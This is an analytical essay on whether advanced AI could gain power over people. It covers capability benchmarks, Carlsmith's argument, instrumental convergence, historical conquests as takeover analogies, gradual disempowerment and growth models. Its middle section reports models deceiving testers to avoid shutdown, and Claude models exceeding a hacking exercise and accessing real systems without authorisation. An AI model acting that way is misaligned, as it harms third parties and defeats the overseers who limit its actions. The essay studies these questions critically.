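Adding more minds may not speed up science much. In the discussion under the guide, the commenter Phil Goetz estimated from four lists of major advances that the number per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000. He blamed organisation, since scientists cannot read most of what others write. Other commenters replied that earlier scientists had already made the easiest discoveries. The estimate is informal, but on either explanation a thousand times as many researchers would make far fewer than a thousand times as many discoveries. Copies of an AI that pooled what they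 learned might avoid the reading problem, but the remaining discoveries would still be harder.

People find the quality form hardest to imagine because they are used to comparing minds with one another. In *My Childhood Role Model*, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a long empty stretch to their right. The picture illustrates what he means by higher intelligence, but it is not evidence that anything could occupy that stretch.

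There is better evidence that human minds are specialised. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If a surgeon cut a baby's optic nerve and reconnected its million fibres in a random but fixed order, the brain would receive exactly the same information as before, but the child would never learn to see properly, because brains can learn to see only when the signals arrive in roughly the expected arrangement. Computers can already predict from a photograph of someone's retina whether that person smokes. They have something like quality superintelligence in that one task, but nobody has built a system that has it across all tasks.

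### What AI could do by late 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives two recent examples of AI's progress in mathematics. One is a formalisation, in the proof-checking language Lean, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The other is computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. In May an AI system proved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to it. Mathematicians already knew that branch, so the success looks more like breadth of knowledge than a kind of thinking beyond human reach.

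AI has also found flaws in work that experts thought was sound. HAWK was a method for signing digital documents, designed to resist attack by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic reported in July that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

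The HAWK attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, or nearly $1,700 an hour. At that rate, running a thousand of the imaginary experts from the earlier example for a working year of 2,000 hours would cost about $3.3 billion, instead of $30 million at $15 an hour. Work at the edge of what models can do may be too expensive to copy a thousand times, at least until prices fall.

In software, agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, but each model has its own strengths. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics tests but trailed an older Anthropic model on software engineering (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

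### The same models at easy tasks and ordinary jobs

*Humanity's First Exam* is a set of 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The average for those five fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

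Much of that drop may come from compounding errors. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴), and a hundred in a row less than 5% of the time. Agents do finish long tasks, so either they make fewer mistakes on those steps or they catch many of their mistakes.

The models' main weakness is visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions about things people can easily see, also found consistent weaknesses.

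The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. These tasks require a model to gather context and use several tools, which most benchmarks avoid because such work is hard to grade. In October, the two best models averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models had met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 came closest, with an average of 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in under a month.

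Hong found that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. Models with failings like these are not yet AGI.

The unevenness of machine abilities offers limited reassurance, because Carlsmith's argument requires only that machines beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as breaking codes. A model that miscounts coffee mugs can still find a flaw in a signature scheme. Human abilities are uneven too. Yampolskiy cites an experiment in which people asked to find the longest route between a set of points, instead of the shortest, did worse than a crude rule of thumb.

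### Copies share their mistakes

Disagreement among human experts is useful because it shows that some of them are wrong. If each expert is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three experts is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Three copies of a model with the same error rate that all make the same mistakes would still be wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

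Real copies fall somewhere in between, because models give partly random answers and can catch some mistakes on a second try. Using a different company's model may not help much, since Kelly and colleagues found simple questions that models from several providers got wrong. Hong adds that models rated their own output above better work by people, which makes a model a poor judge of its copies. Qi thinks AI will need diverse ideas to make original discoveries, and a thousand copies of one mind offer little diversity.

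Errors spread faster among copies of an AI than among people, but so do corrections. Developers who find a mistake can correct it in every copy at once, which no medical school can do for its graduates.

### Chips, electricity and people

A file of weights does nothing until somebody runs it on a computer. Hinton describes a trade-off in which software can be copied, but digital machines need a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, while brains need little energy and grow by themselves. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, whereas a single top-end AI chip uses about a kilowatt, enough for fifty brains. The largest models need several chips, although those chips can serve many users at once.

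Parents in a farming village can produce a new human brain without a factory, but a new AI chip depends on thousands of companies. A Dutch company, ASML, makes nearly all the machines that print the finest circuits, and most of the factories that use them for AI chips are in Taiwan. AI also depends on people to mine copper, run the power grid and replace parts that fail. Even Hinton's digital immortality requires somebody to keep a copy of the model's weights and build a machine that can run it.

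For now, AI depends on people. This gives people some leverage, but it does not guarantee that AI will obey them. Humans would starve without crops, yet crops do not control what humans do. To use their leverage, people would have to be willing to withhold chips and electricity, which companies make a great deal of money by selling. Robots might one day end the dependence, but they would have to dig the mines, build the chip factories and repair one another, and no robots can yet do all of that without people.

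## Would greater intelligence give machines power over people?

A system could outperform every living mathematician and programmer and still have no control over the chips and power stations it runs on. Critics of the second species argument think its defenders don't explain how greater ability would put machines in charge.

### What "smarter" covers

In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), the newsletter writer Mike Brock objects that the word "smarter" combines several claims: that a system is better at some task, that it is better in general, and that it can pursue a future of its own choosing. Evidence that AI is better at a task does not establish the other claims. The gorilla comparison illustrates helplessness, but it doesn't show which abilities would make people helpless or how a machine would use those abilities to gain power over people who resist.

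Brock adds that experts don't agree on what to measure. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Bostrom uses the word for skill at finding ways to achieve a goal, and OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work. A program that was very good at selling products would do well by OpenAI's standard, but its sales would not show that it could learn an unfamiliar job.

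Carlsmith had already rebuilt the argument in a way that avoids the word. As Carlsmith sets it out, the danger comes from systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, which include hacking.
- *Agentic planning*: it acts as an agent, making plans and carrying them out.
- *Strategic awareness*: its model of the world is good enough to work out what power would do for it. The system can judge what would happen if it had more computing power, or tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a person can, and it uses those judgements in its plans.

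AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans its moves, but its model of the world contains only a Go board. A chatbot that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it writes the plan to advance an objective. Today's agents come much closer. They can discuss what would happen if someone switched them off, but it is less clear how much this knowledge affects their plans.

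Carlsmith then argues in six steps, each of which assumes the ones above it. The table gives his 2021 estimates.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
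| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives Carlsmith's original overall estimate of about 5%, or about 8% if people could already build such systems and the other figures stayed the same. He called his numbers highly unstable, but they show where he thought capable machines might still fail to gain control. Even after machines had done a trillion dollars of damage, he thought people would more likely than not stop them short of a complete takeover.

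This answers most of Brock's complaint, because critics can dispute each step separately. The remaining weakness is that Carlsmith defines advanced capability partly by whether a task "grants" power, so his definition assumes some of what Brock wants to see argued. Carlsmith concedes that the tasks that bring power change with circumstances. A system that hacked better than any human would have been formidable in 2021, but it would be less so if every bank had an equally good system looking for the same security flaws.

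### Would a machine want power?

LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, disputes that more intelligent machines would want power. In a post on Twitter he called it a fallacy to equate intelligence with dominance. Even among people, he wrote, the cleverest are not the ones in charge, and often they don't want to be. He thinks some people have a drive to dominate because humans evolved in hierarchical groups. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have similar drives, while orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary, don't. He expects that engineers will not give AI this drive, and that it will therefore resemble a brilliant adviser who has no wish to replace the less brilliant politician he works for.

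The usual reply is that a machine could seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because power is useful for almost any goal. Bostrom called this *instrumental convergence*, building on earlier work by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. An agent can't finish its task if somebody switches it off, so even a robot that only fetches coffee, in Russell's example, has a reason to stay switched on. An agent also won't finish its task if somebody gives it a different goal. Money, computing power and better technology help with most tasks too.

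The reply shows that power would be useful to a machine, but not that a machine would seek it. A robot that seized a power station to protect one cup of coffee would gain little and would probably be switched off sooner. Seeking power makes more sense for an agent with a large goal and a long time to achieve it. The reply is therefore only as strong as the case for expecting machines to have such goals, which is the part of his own argument that Ngo was least sure of.

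LeCun's comparison of AI to an adviser is also less reassuring than he intends. Stalin's post as general secretary of the Communist Party looked like an administrative job when he took it in 1922, but he used it to fill the party with people who owed him their positions. Most advisers never try anything similar, partly because they don't want to and partly because courts, colleagues and rivals would stop them. An AI adviser would need either the same restraints or reliably modest goals. LeCun expects engineers to give it such goals, but Pachocki, who builds these systems, thinks nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of how to do that.

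### Imitation or strategy

Researchers have reported many cases of models deceiving people in tests, often to avoid being shut down. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, argues that this is mimicry. Language models learn from human writing, much of it about people trying to survive, so they produce similar behaviour when a test prompts it. He adds that the theory of instrumental convergence assumed a machine with one fixed, final goal, whereas a language model serves the changing goals of its millions of users.

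Events in the summer of 2026 bear on his argument. In a hacking exercise, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

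Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three other incidents, after a contractor's misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Nobody had given these models a lasting goal, but the temporary goal of the exercise was enough to lead them into harmful steps. That weakens Estep's point about final goals, because an agent can have instrumental reasons for as long as its task lasts. It doesn't show that the models had a goal of gaining power that outlasted the task, and Mythos 5 took no harmful steps in 34 of the 43 runs.

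Imitation could also explain the incidents, since hackers in books and online forums often break rules. Researchers could try to distinguish the explanations by changing only whether breaking the rules would help. A model imitating a hacker should break them about as often either way, while a strategic model should break them mainly when it helps.

A person trying to switch a machine off still faces resistance even if the machine is only imitating characters in novels. The cause matters more for predicting how later systems will behave. Developers might reduce imitation by changing a model's training data, but strategic resistance should become more effective as models get better at planning.

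### People with better tools

Narayanan and Kapoor question whether AI could gain power over people more than whether it would want to. Like Boyd and colleagues, they attribute human power more to knowledge and tools than to biology. Because AI adds to those tools, they think AI on its own should be compared with people using AI.

They also doubt that there is much room above human performance at most tasks. In slides based on their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan distinguishes three limits on performance. In chess, people lose because they can't calculate enough. In writing, the limits are intrinsic to the task, and in medical research, the limit is existing knowledge. Faster thinking therefore helps much more in chess than in the other two. He argues that most tasks aren't like chess, and he expects most human work to become specifying what AI should do and keeping it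 under control.

His example of work that people have kept doing is radiology. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because machines would obviously outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades.

This argument depends on people continuing to improve on what AI can do alone. In chess, for some years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a person working with a chess program could beat the program playing alone. The programs kept improving, and today a person who overrules one usually makes its play worse. Once that happens in a field, people with AI are no stronger than AI alone, and insisting on a human decision leads to lost games, sales or battles.

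### Forecasting after two years of tournaments

To make their view testable, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments that pit AI systems against a team of professional forecasters. The table gives the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

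| Tournament | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that either team was better. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

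The prediction has therefore held so far, but most of the gap closed in about a year. Both teams may be close to the best anyone can do, since some outcomes, such as coin tosses, cannot be predicted by thinking harder. Or AI may be passing human performance as it continues to improve. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, leans towards expecting further improvement, noting that some of the systems' failings, such as trouble reading certain web pages, look easy to fix.

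A ceiling on accuracy wouldn't limit how many forecasts a system can make. De Neufville says a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. One system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board to answer a single question. An organisation that could get forecasts like this for every decision would have an advantage over one that occasionally convened ten experts, even if the experts were just as accurate.

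A forecaster can make money on a betting exchange by being better than the people it bets against, even if it is far from perfect. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander recounts meeting a company founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. That takes almost 16 doublings, or about one every two weeks.

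### Persuasion and the assistant as bodyguard

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, though there is less evidence on this one. In an experiment that Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in 2025, 900 people debated either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4 model online. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. But people lose nothing by changing their minds about a topic like school uniforms, and the experiment did not test whether GPT-4 could persuade them to do something harmful to themselves, such as emptying a bank account for a stranger.

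A machine could recruit many people even if most were hard to persuade. If it could persuade just one in ten thousand of AI's billion or more users to do something for it, it would have at least 100,000 helpers.

LeCun expects people to be protected from manipulative AIs by their own AI assistants, which will be at least as clever and will work like spam filters. He also argues that countermeasures have followed every earlier technology, and that new methods spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) set out his argument in *Why They Disagree*, for which they used language models to extract guests' arguments from Lex Fridman's technology podcast.

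The filter would have to act in its user's interests and avoid sharing the attacker's blind spots, which is hard to ensure if both are copies of the same model. It would also decide which messages a person sees, so people would gain protection from other people's machines by handing part of their judgement to their own.

Koçak and colleagues compare LeCun with Yampolskiy, who likens a permanent guarantee of control over superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Yampolskiy argues that such a guarantee would require writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. If failures are recoverable, Yampolskiy's standard is stricter than necessary, because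 people could fix each bug as it appeared. LeCun's cat-and-mouse analogy assumes that people survive every round.

### How a few hundred men took two empires

Cases of a small group gaining power over a large one are better documented in human history than in biology. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, whose army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, cited both conquests in a 2020 essay as precedents for a takeover by AI.

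Disease explains much of what happened, but it came at different points in the two conquests. Cortés had seized the Aztec ruler Moctezuma before smallpox reached the capital. The Aztecs then drove the Spaniards out in June 1520, killing hundreds of them. The epidemic struck that autumn and killed Moctezuma's successor and a great many others, though it also killed the Spaniards' local allies. In Peru, a European disease may have arrived before Pizarro. The emperor Huayna Capac died suddenly in the 1520s, perhaps from smallpox, and two of his sons fought a civil war over the throne. One of them, Atahualpa, had only just won when Pizarro appeared.

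Local allies mattered even more. When Cortés came back to besiege Tenochtitlan in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local soldiers, many of them from Tlaxcala, a state that had long been at war with the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans had their own aims and probably saw the Spaniards as useful newcomers. Pizarro also had support from peoples the Incas had conquered.

The Portuguese capture of Malacca, a port in what is now Malaysia, offers a rough check on how much disease mattered. Afonso de Albuquerque took it in 1511 with little more than a thousand men, and disease gave him no comparable advantage because Asia and Europe had exchanged infections for centuries. However, he captured a single port rather than an empire. Other expeditions failed outright, including Pánfilo de Narváez's march into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom only four survived.

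The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru did not involve a difference in intelligence. The Spaniards had steel, horses, ocean-going ships and useful information. Pizarro knew how Cortés had taken a ruler hostage, while Atahualpa had probably never heard of Mexico. The conquests therefore count against the idea that greater intelligence brings power. They also weaken two reassuring assumptions, that people would be safe because they outnumbered a hostile machine and that only a superintelligent machine would be dangerous. A machine in Cortés's position would need people who thought they were using it against their rivals, and the companies and governments competing over AI already have rivals.

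The comparison fails in one important way, because an AI runs on equipment that somebody else owns and can, for now, disconnect. Cortés's men carried their own swords and could live on captured maize, and the Aztecs had no comparable way to stop them.

### Bees, wolves and horses

Animals of unequal ability often live together without either side losing much. In Ethiopia, monkeys called geladas let wolves wander among them, even though a wolf could easily take their young. The wolves mostly leave the young alone and hunt rodents in the same grassland. People could wipe out honeybees but protect them because bees pollinate crops. People and jellyfish generally avoid each other, and most people never think about plankton.

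Some optimists conclude that a superintelligence would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. They argue that greater ability would make it easier to destroy humanity, but also easier to find energy elsewhere or strike a bargain, so there is no reason to expect more destruction than we already see in nature.

That inference gives every pair of species equal weight, but people, unlike plankton, occupy the best land, use a great deal of energy and could try to switch the machines off. Large animals that needed the same land as people are a closer comparison, and human indifference did not keep most of the largest species from dying out.

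Mutual benefit lasts only as long as the weaker side supplies something the stronger can't get more cheaply elsewhere. Around 1915 the United States had about 26 million horses and mules, which pulled its ploughs and delivery carts. By 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over, about 3 million were left. The population fell without any conflict, because owners stopped breeding replacements.

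Domestication can suit an animal. A pet cat eats regularly and rarely meets a predator, and there are far more cats than there would be without people. But cats don't decide how many kittens are born or whether a cat keeps its home. If people were in that position, they might live comfortably but would still have lost the control over their future that the second species argument is about.

### Handing over the decisions

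People could also hand over control without a conflict, which Estep calls *instrumental succession*. He notes that AI companies already do for their systems nearly everything that the theory of instrumental convergence predicts a power-seeking machine would do for itself. They protect their models from theft and interference, improve them, and acquire money, chips and electricity to run them. They do this for ordinary commercial reasons, and none of it requires a model to want anything. As companies delegate more of the work, Estep expects the systems to start doing these things themselves.

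He compares the process to a car with full controls for a human driver and a computer that learns from everything the driver does. The computer gradually takes over, until one day the steering wheel no longer works. He adds that in real organisations nobody plans the change and hardly anyone notices it. Before February 2025, Anthropic's Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company added to its software. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, and the engineers mainly directed and reviewed the work.

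Human review of AI decisions is hard to sustain. If an AI agent makes a thousand decisions a day and a person needs ten minutes to check each one, checking them all takes about 167 hours, or the full-time work of 21 people. A firm that checks one decision in twenty needs about one person, and it can undercut a competitor that checks everything. Each reduction in checking may look reasonable, especially if the agent has a good record.

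People can delegate decisions to AI without losing control of it. A prime minister who leaves the budget to the finance minister can still dismiss the finance minister. People keep similar power over an AI system as long as they can tell when it is doing badly, they have something to replace it with, and those who depend on it are willing to put up with the disruption. All three conditions would be harder to meet in hospitals and power grids.

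Estep acknowledges a parallel with *gradual disempowerment*, the subject of a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI could do the work and fight the wars, institutions would have less reason to care what people wanted, even if every AI system did exactly as it was told. On this account, people could lose influence simply because machines were cheaper, even if the machines were no cleverer than the people they replaced and did not seek power.

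Estep is more hopeful. He thinks the interests of an AI and its controllers may converge so closely that a struggle never arises. He recommends that people merge with AI and that the major systems merge into a single global one, which would face no threats and so have little reason to keep expanding. But the controllers are a small number of companies and governments, and everyone else could lose their say even if those few were in complete harmony with their machines. His optimism also fits poorly with his own theory of imitation, because human writing contains many rulers who faced no serious threat and expanded anyway.

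### Why the risk was low in July

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers did not intend. It argued that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder forms. It called those safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from unknown, pervasive misalignment.

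In October, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk as of July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found that the company's report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly quick and relied entirely on an internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it removed nothing.

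A more capable model can pose a greater risk even if its goals are no worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 2% chance of attempting something catastrophic in a given year, and that such an attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding. The annual risk is 0.02 × 0.01, or one in 5,000. If a more capable model were just as likely to try but would succeed half the time, the risk would be 0.02 × 0.5, or one in 100.

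If limited ability keeps the risk low, progress removes that protection unless better alignment and safeguards replace it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's own report lists as a limitation that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, so a judgement about July's models may not hold for their successors.

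## What changes when a technology can do the inventing?

Steam engines helped people build better steam engines by pumping water out of coal mines and driving the machines that cut more accurate cylinders. But a person had to think of each improvement, so progress depended on how many people worked on the problem and how good they were. An AGI could do nearly all of that thinking. The number of inventors would then depend on the number of chips and how efficiently the software used them, and the AGIs could work on improving both.

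In *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Clark compares a technology that can invent to a 3D printer that could print itself a finer print head without outside technology. He thinks no technology like this has ever existed, and that AI could become one within two years.

Human populations once grew through a similar loop. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that larger populations had more ideas, and that better techniques fed larger populations. This would explain why population growth sped up for most of history. The loop broke in the twentieth century because people in rich countries have fewer children. AI systems that could do research would restore the loop, since a richer economy can buy more computers even if it doesn't raise more scientists.

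### From a better machine to an explosion

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design one better still, and so on. Good argued that the result would be an intelligence explosion.

This shows that improvement could continue without people, but not that it would speed up or go very far. Suppose a machine scores 100 on an ability scale, and the next generation gains 10 points, the one after that 5, then 2.5, with the gain halving each time. The machines keep improving forever but never reach 120. If each generation is instead 10% better than the last, the score after fifty generations is nearly 12,000. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument is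 consistent with either pattern.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, looked for earlier accelerations in economic history. In a 2000 paper he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three periods of roughly exponential growth, which he called growth modes.

| Growth mode | Time for the economy to double | Compared with the mode before |
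|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times as fast |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 times as fast |

The industrial figure is the pace that Hanson's fitted curve approaches. The world economy has never actually doubled that fast, and at recent growth rates doubling takes about 20 years.

If another growth mode sped up growth by as much as farming and industry did, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson thought the pattern only weakly suggested that this might happen. Two accelerations are very few to extrapolate from, and economists estimate world output before modern times largely from guesses about how many people were alive and how close they lived to subsistence. Physical production would also have to change a great deal. An advanced chip spends about three months in the factory, and an economy that doubles every fortnight would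 double about six times in that period.

The growth modes are better evidence against assuming that growth will stay near its present rate because it always has. American income per person has grown about 2% a year for roughly 150 years, a short and unusual stretch of human history.

### When ideas pay for researchers

Whether self-improvement fizzles out or explodes depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists often use an equation that Charles Jones, now at Stanford, proposed in the 1990s:

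dA/dt = δ·A^φ·L^λ

A is the stock of ideas, which economists measure by how much technology has improved, and dA/dt is how fast that stock is growing. L is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, the gain in speed is smaller. The exponent φ describes how old ideas affect the search for new ones. A positive φ means they help, as the microscope helped biologists. A negative φ means the easy discoveries have been made and the remaining ones take more work.

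While people do the research, L grows slowly. Now suppose that AI does it, and that every doubling of A also doubles L, because better technology supports twice as many AI researchers. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = (a constant) × A^(φ + λ)

If φ + λ is 1, technology grows exponentially, with each doubling taking as long as the last. If the sum is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If it is more than 1, each doubling takes less time, and growth is faster than exponential.

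In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues found that keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The productivity of chip research fell by about 0.2% for every 1% rise in the number of transistors on a chip. Across the American economy, research productivity fell by about 3.1% for every 1% improvement in technology. If λ is 1, these rates imply that φ is about 0.8 for chips (1 − 0.2) and about −2.1 for the economy (1 − 3.1).

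| | Chips | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| φ, with λ = 1 | 0.8 | −2.1 |
| φ + λ | 1.8 | −1.1 |
| Growth rate after A doubles | 1.74 times as high | 0.23 times as high |
| If the first doubling takes | 2 years | 50 years |
| the second takes | 14 months | 214 years |
| and the third takes | 8 months | About 920 years |

The two estimates imply opposite outcomes. With the chip figure, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into the first 4.7 years. That is physically impossible, so the equation would have to stop holding at some point, but it might hold long enough to matter. With the figure for the whole economy, research that built on its own results would slow almost to a halt.

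A lower λ does not change either answer, provided that φ is re-estimated to match, because the historical data mainly show how much progress each doubling of research effort has produced. Each doubling produced about five doublings of the technology in chips, and about a third of a doubling in the economy as a whole. The loop accelerates if a doubling of research effort produces more than one doubling of the technology.

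Neither estimate covers AI research. AI software resembles chips in that developers can quickly test an improvement and measure the result. Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, guessed in 2025 that doubling research effort produces slightly more than one doubling of software efficiency, but their plausible range included values well below one doubling.

Progress could also be very fast without any such loop, if research effort grew quickly for other reasons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. It expects AI research effort to grow about 25-fold a year once it rivals the human total, because the computing power available for running AI grows 2.5-fold a year and each unit of it does ten times as much work. Even the pessimistic figure for the whole economy implies rapid progress at that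 rate:

- With human researchers, 4% ÷ 3.1 ≈ 1.3% a year, which is close to how fast technology has in fact improved.
- With AI researchers, a 25-fold rise is about 4.6 doublings of effort a year, and 4.6 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 1.5 doublings of technology a year.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more cautiously that a century of progress could happen in less than a decade. As an illustration, it compresses the years since 1925 into a decade, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People would have to make such decisions with the same brains and institutions in a tenth of the time.

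### Weak links

The growth equation treats research effort as a single quantity. But research consists of different tasks, and slow ones can hold up the whole process, much as testing and reviewing hold up software releases. If tasks that make up a tenth of the total research time can't be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast.

| Speed-up of the other nine-tenths | Speed-up of the whole |
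|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times |
| Unlimited | 10 times |

In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled how economic growth might change if AI could do the inventing. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which summarises the model, AI could in principle take over the search for ideas and produce runaway growth, but sectors that are hard to improve would keep growth within bounds.

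Computing shows how much weak links can matter. Charles Jones, quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), remarks that a desktop computer today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. The American economy kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Software makes up about 2% of the economy, so by the same reasoning, infinite free software would make the country only about 2% richer.

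Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machine productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than labour productivity. Automation raises growth mainly because it moves work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. In their model it accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave. But as each task moves to machines, the tasks people still do become a larger share of the cost, and growth accelerates only when very few of those tasks are left.

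Forecasts from this kind of model surprise people who work on AI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti forecast 4% higher output by 2040 and a growth explosion that might be detectable some time after 2100. Even in their fastest scenario, growth reaches only 13% a year by 2040. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) forecasts annual growth of at least 30% by then, because its author thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

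Other economists accept weak links but doubt that they prevent explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks, as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments on both sides and finds that growth models consistently predict explosive growth if AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks. It judges explosive growth this century about as likely as not if automation is nearly complete.

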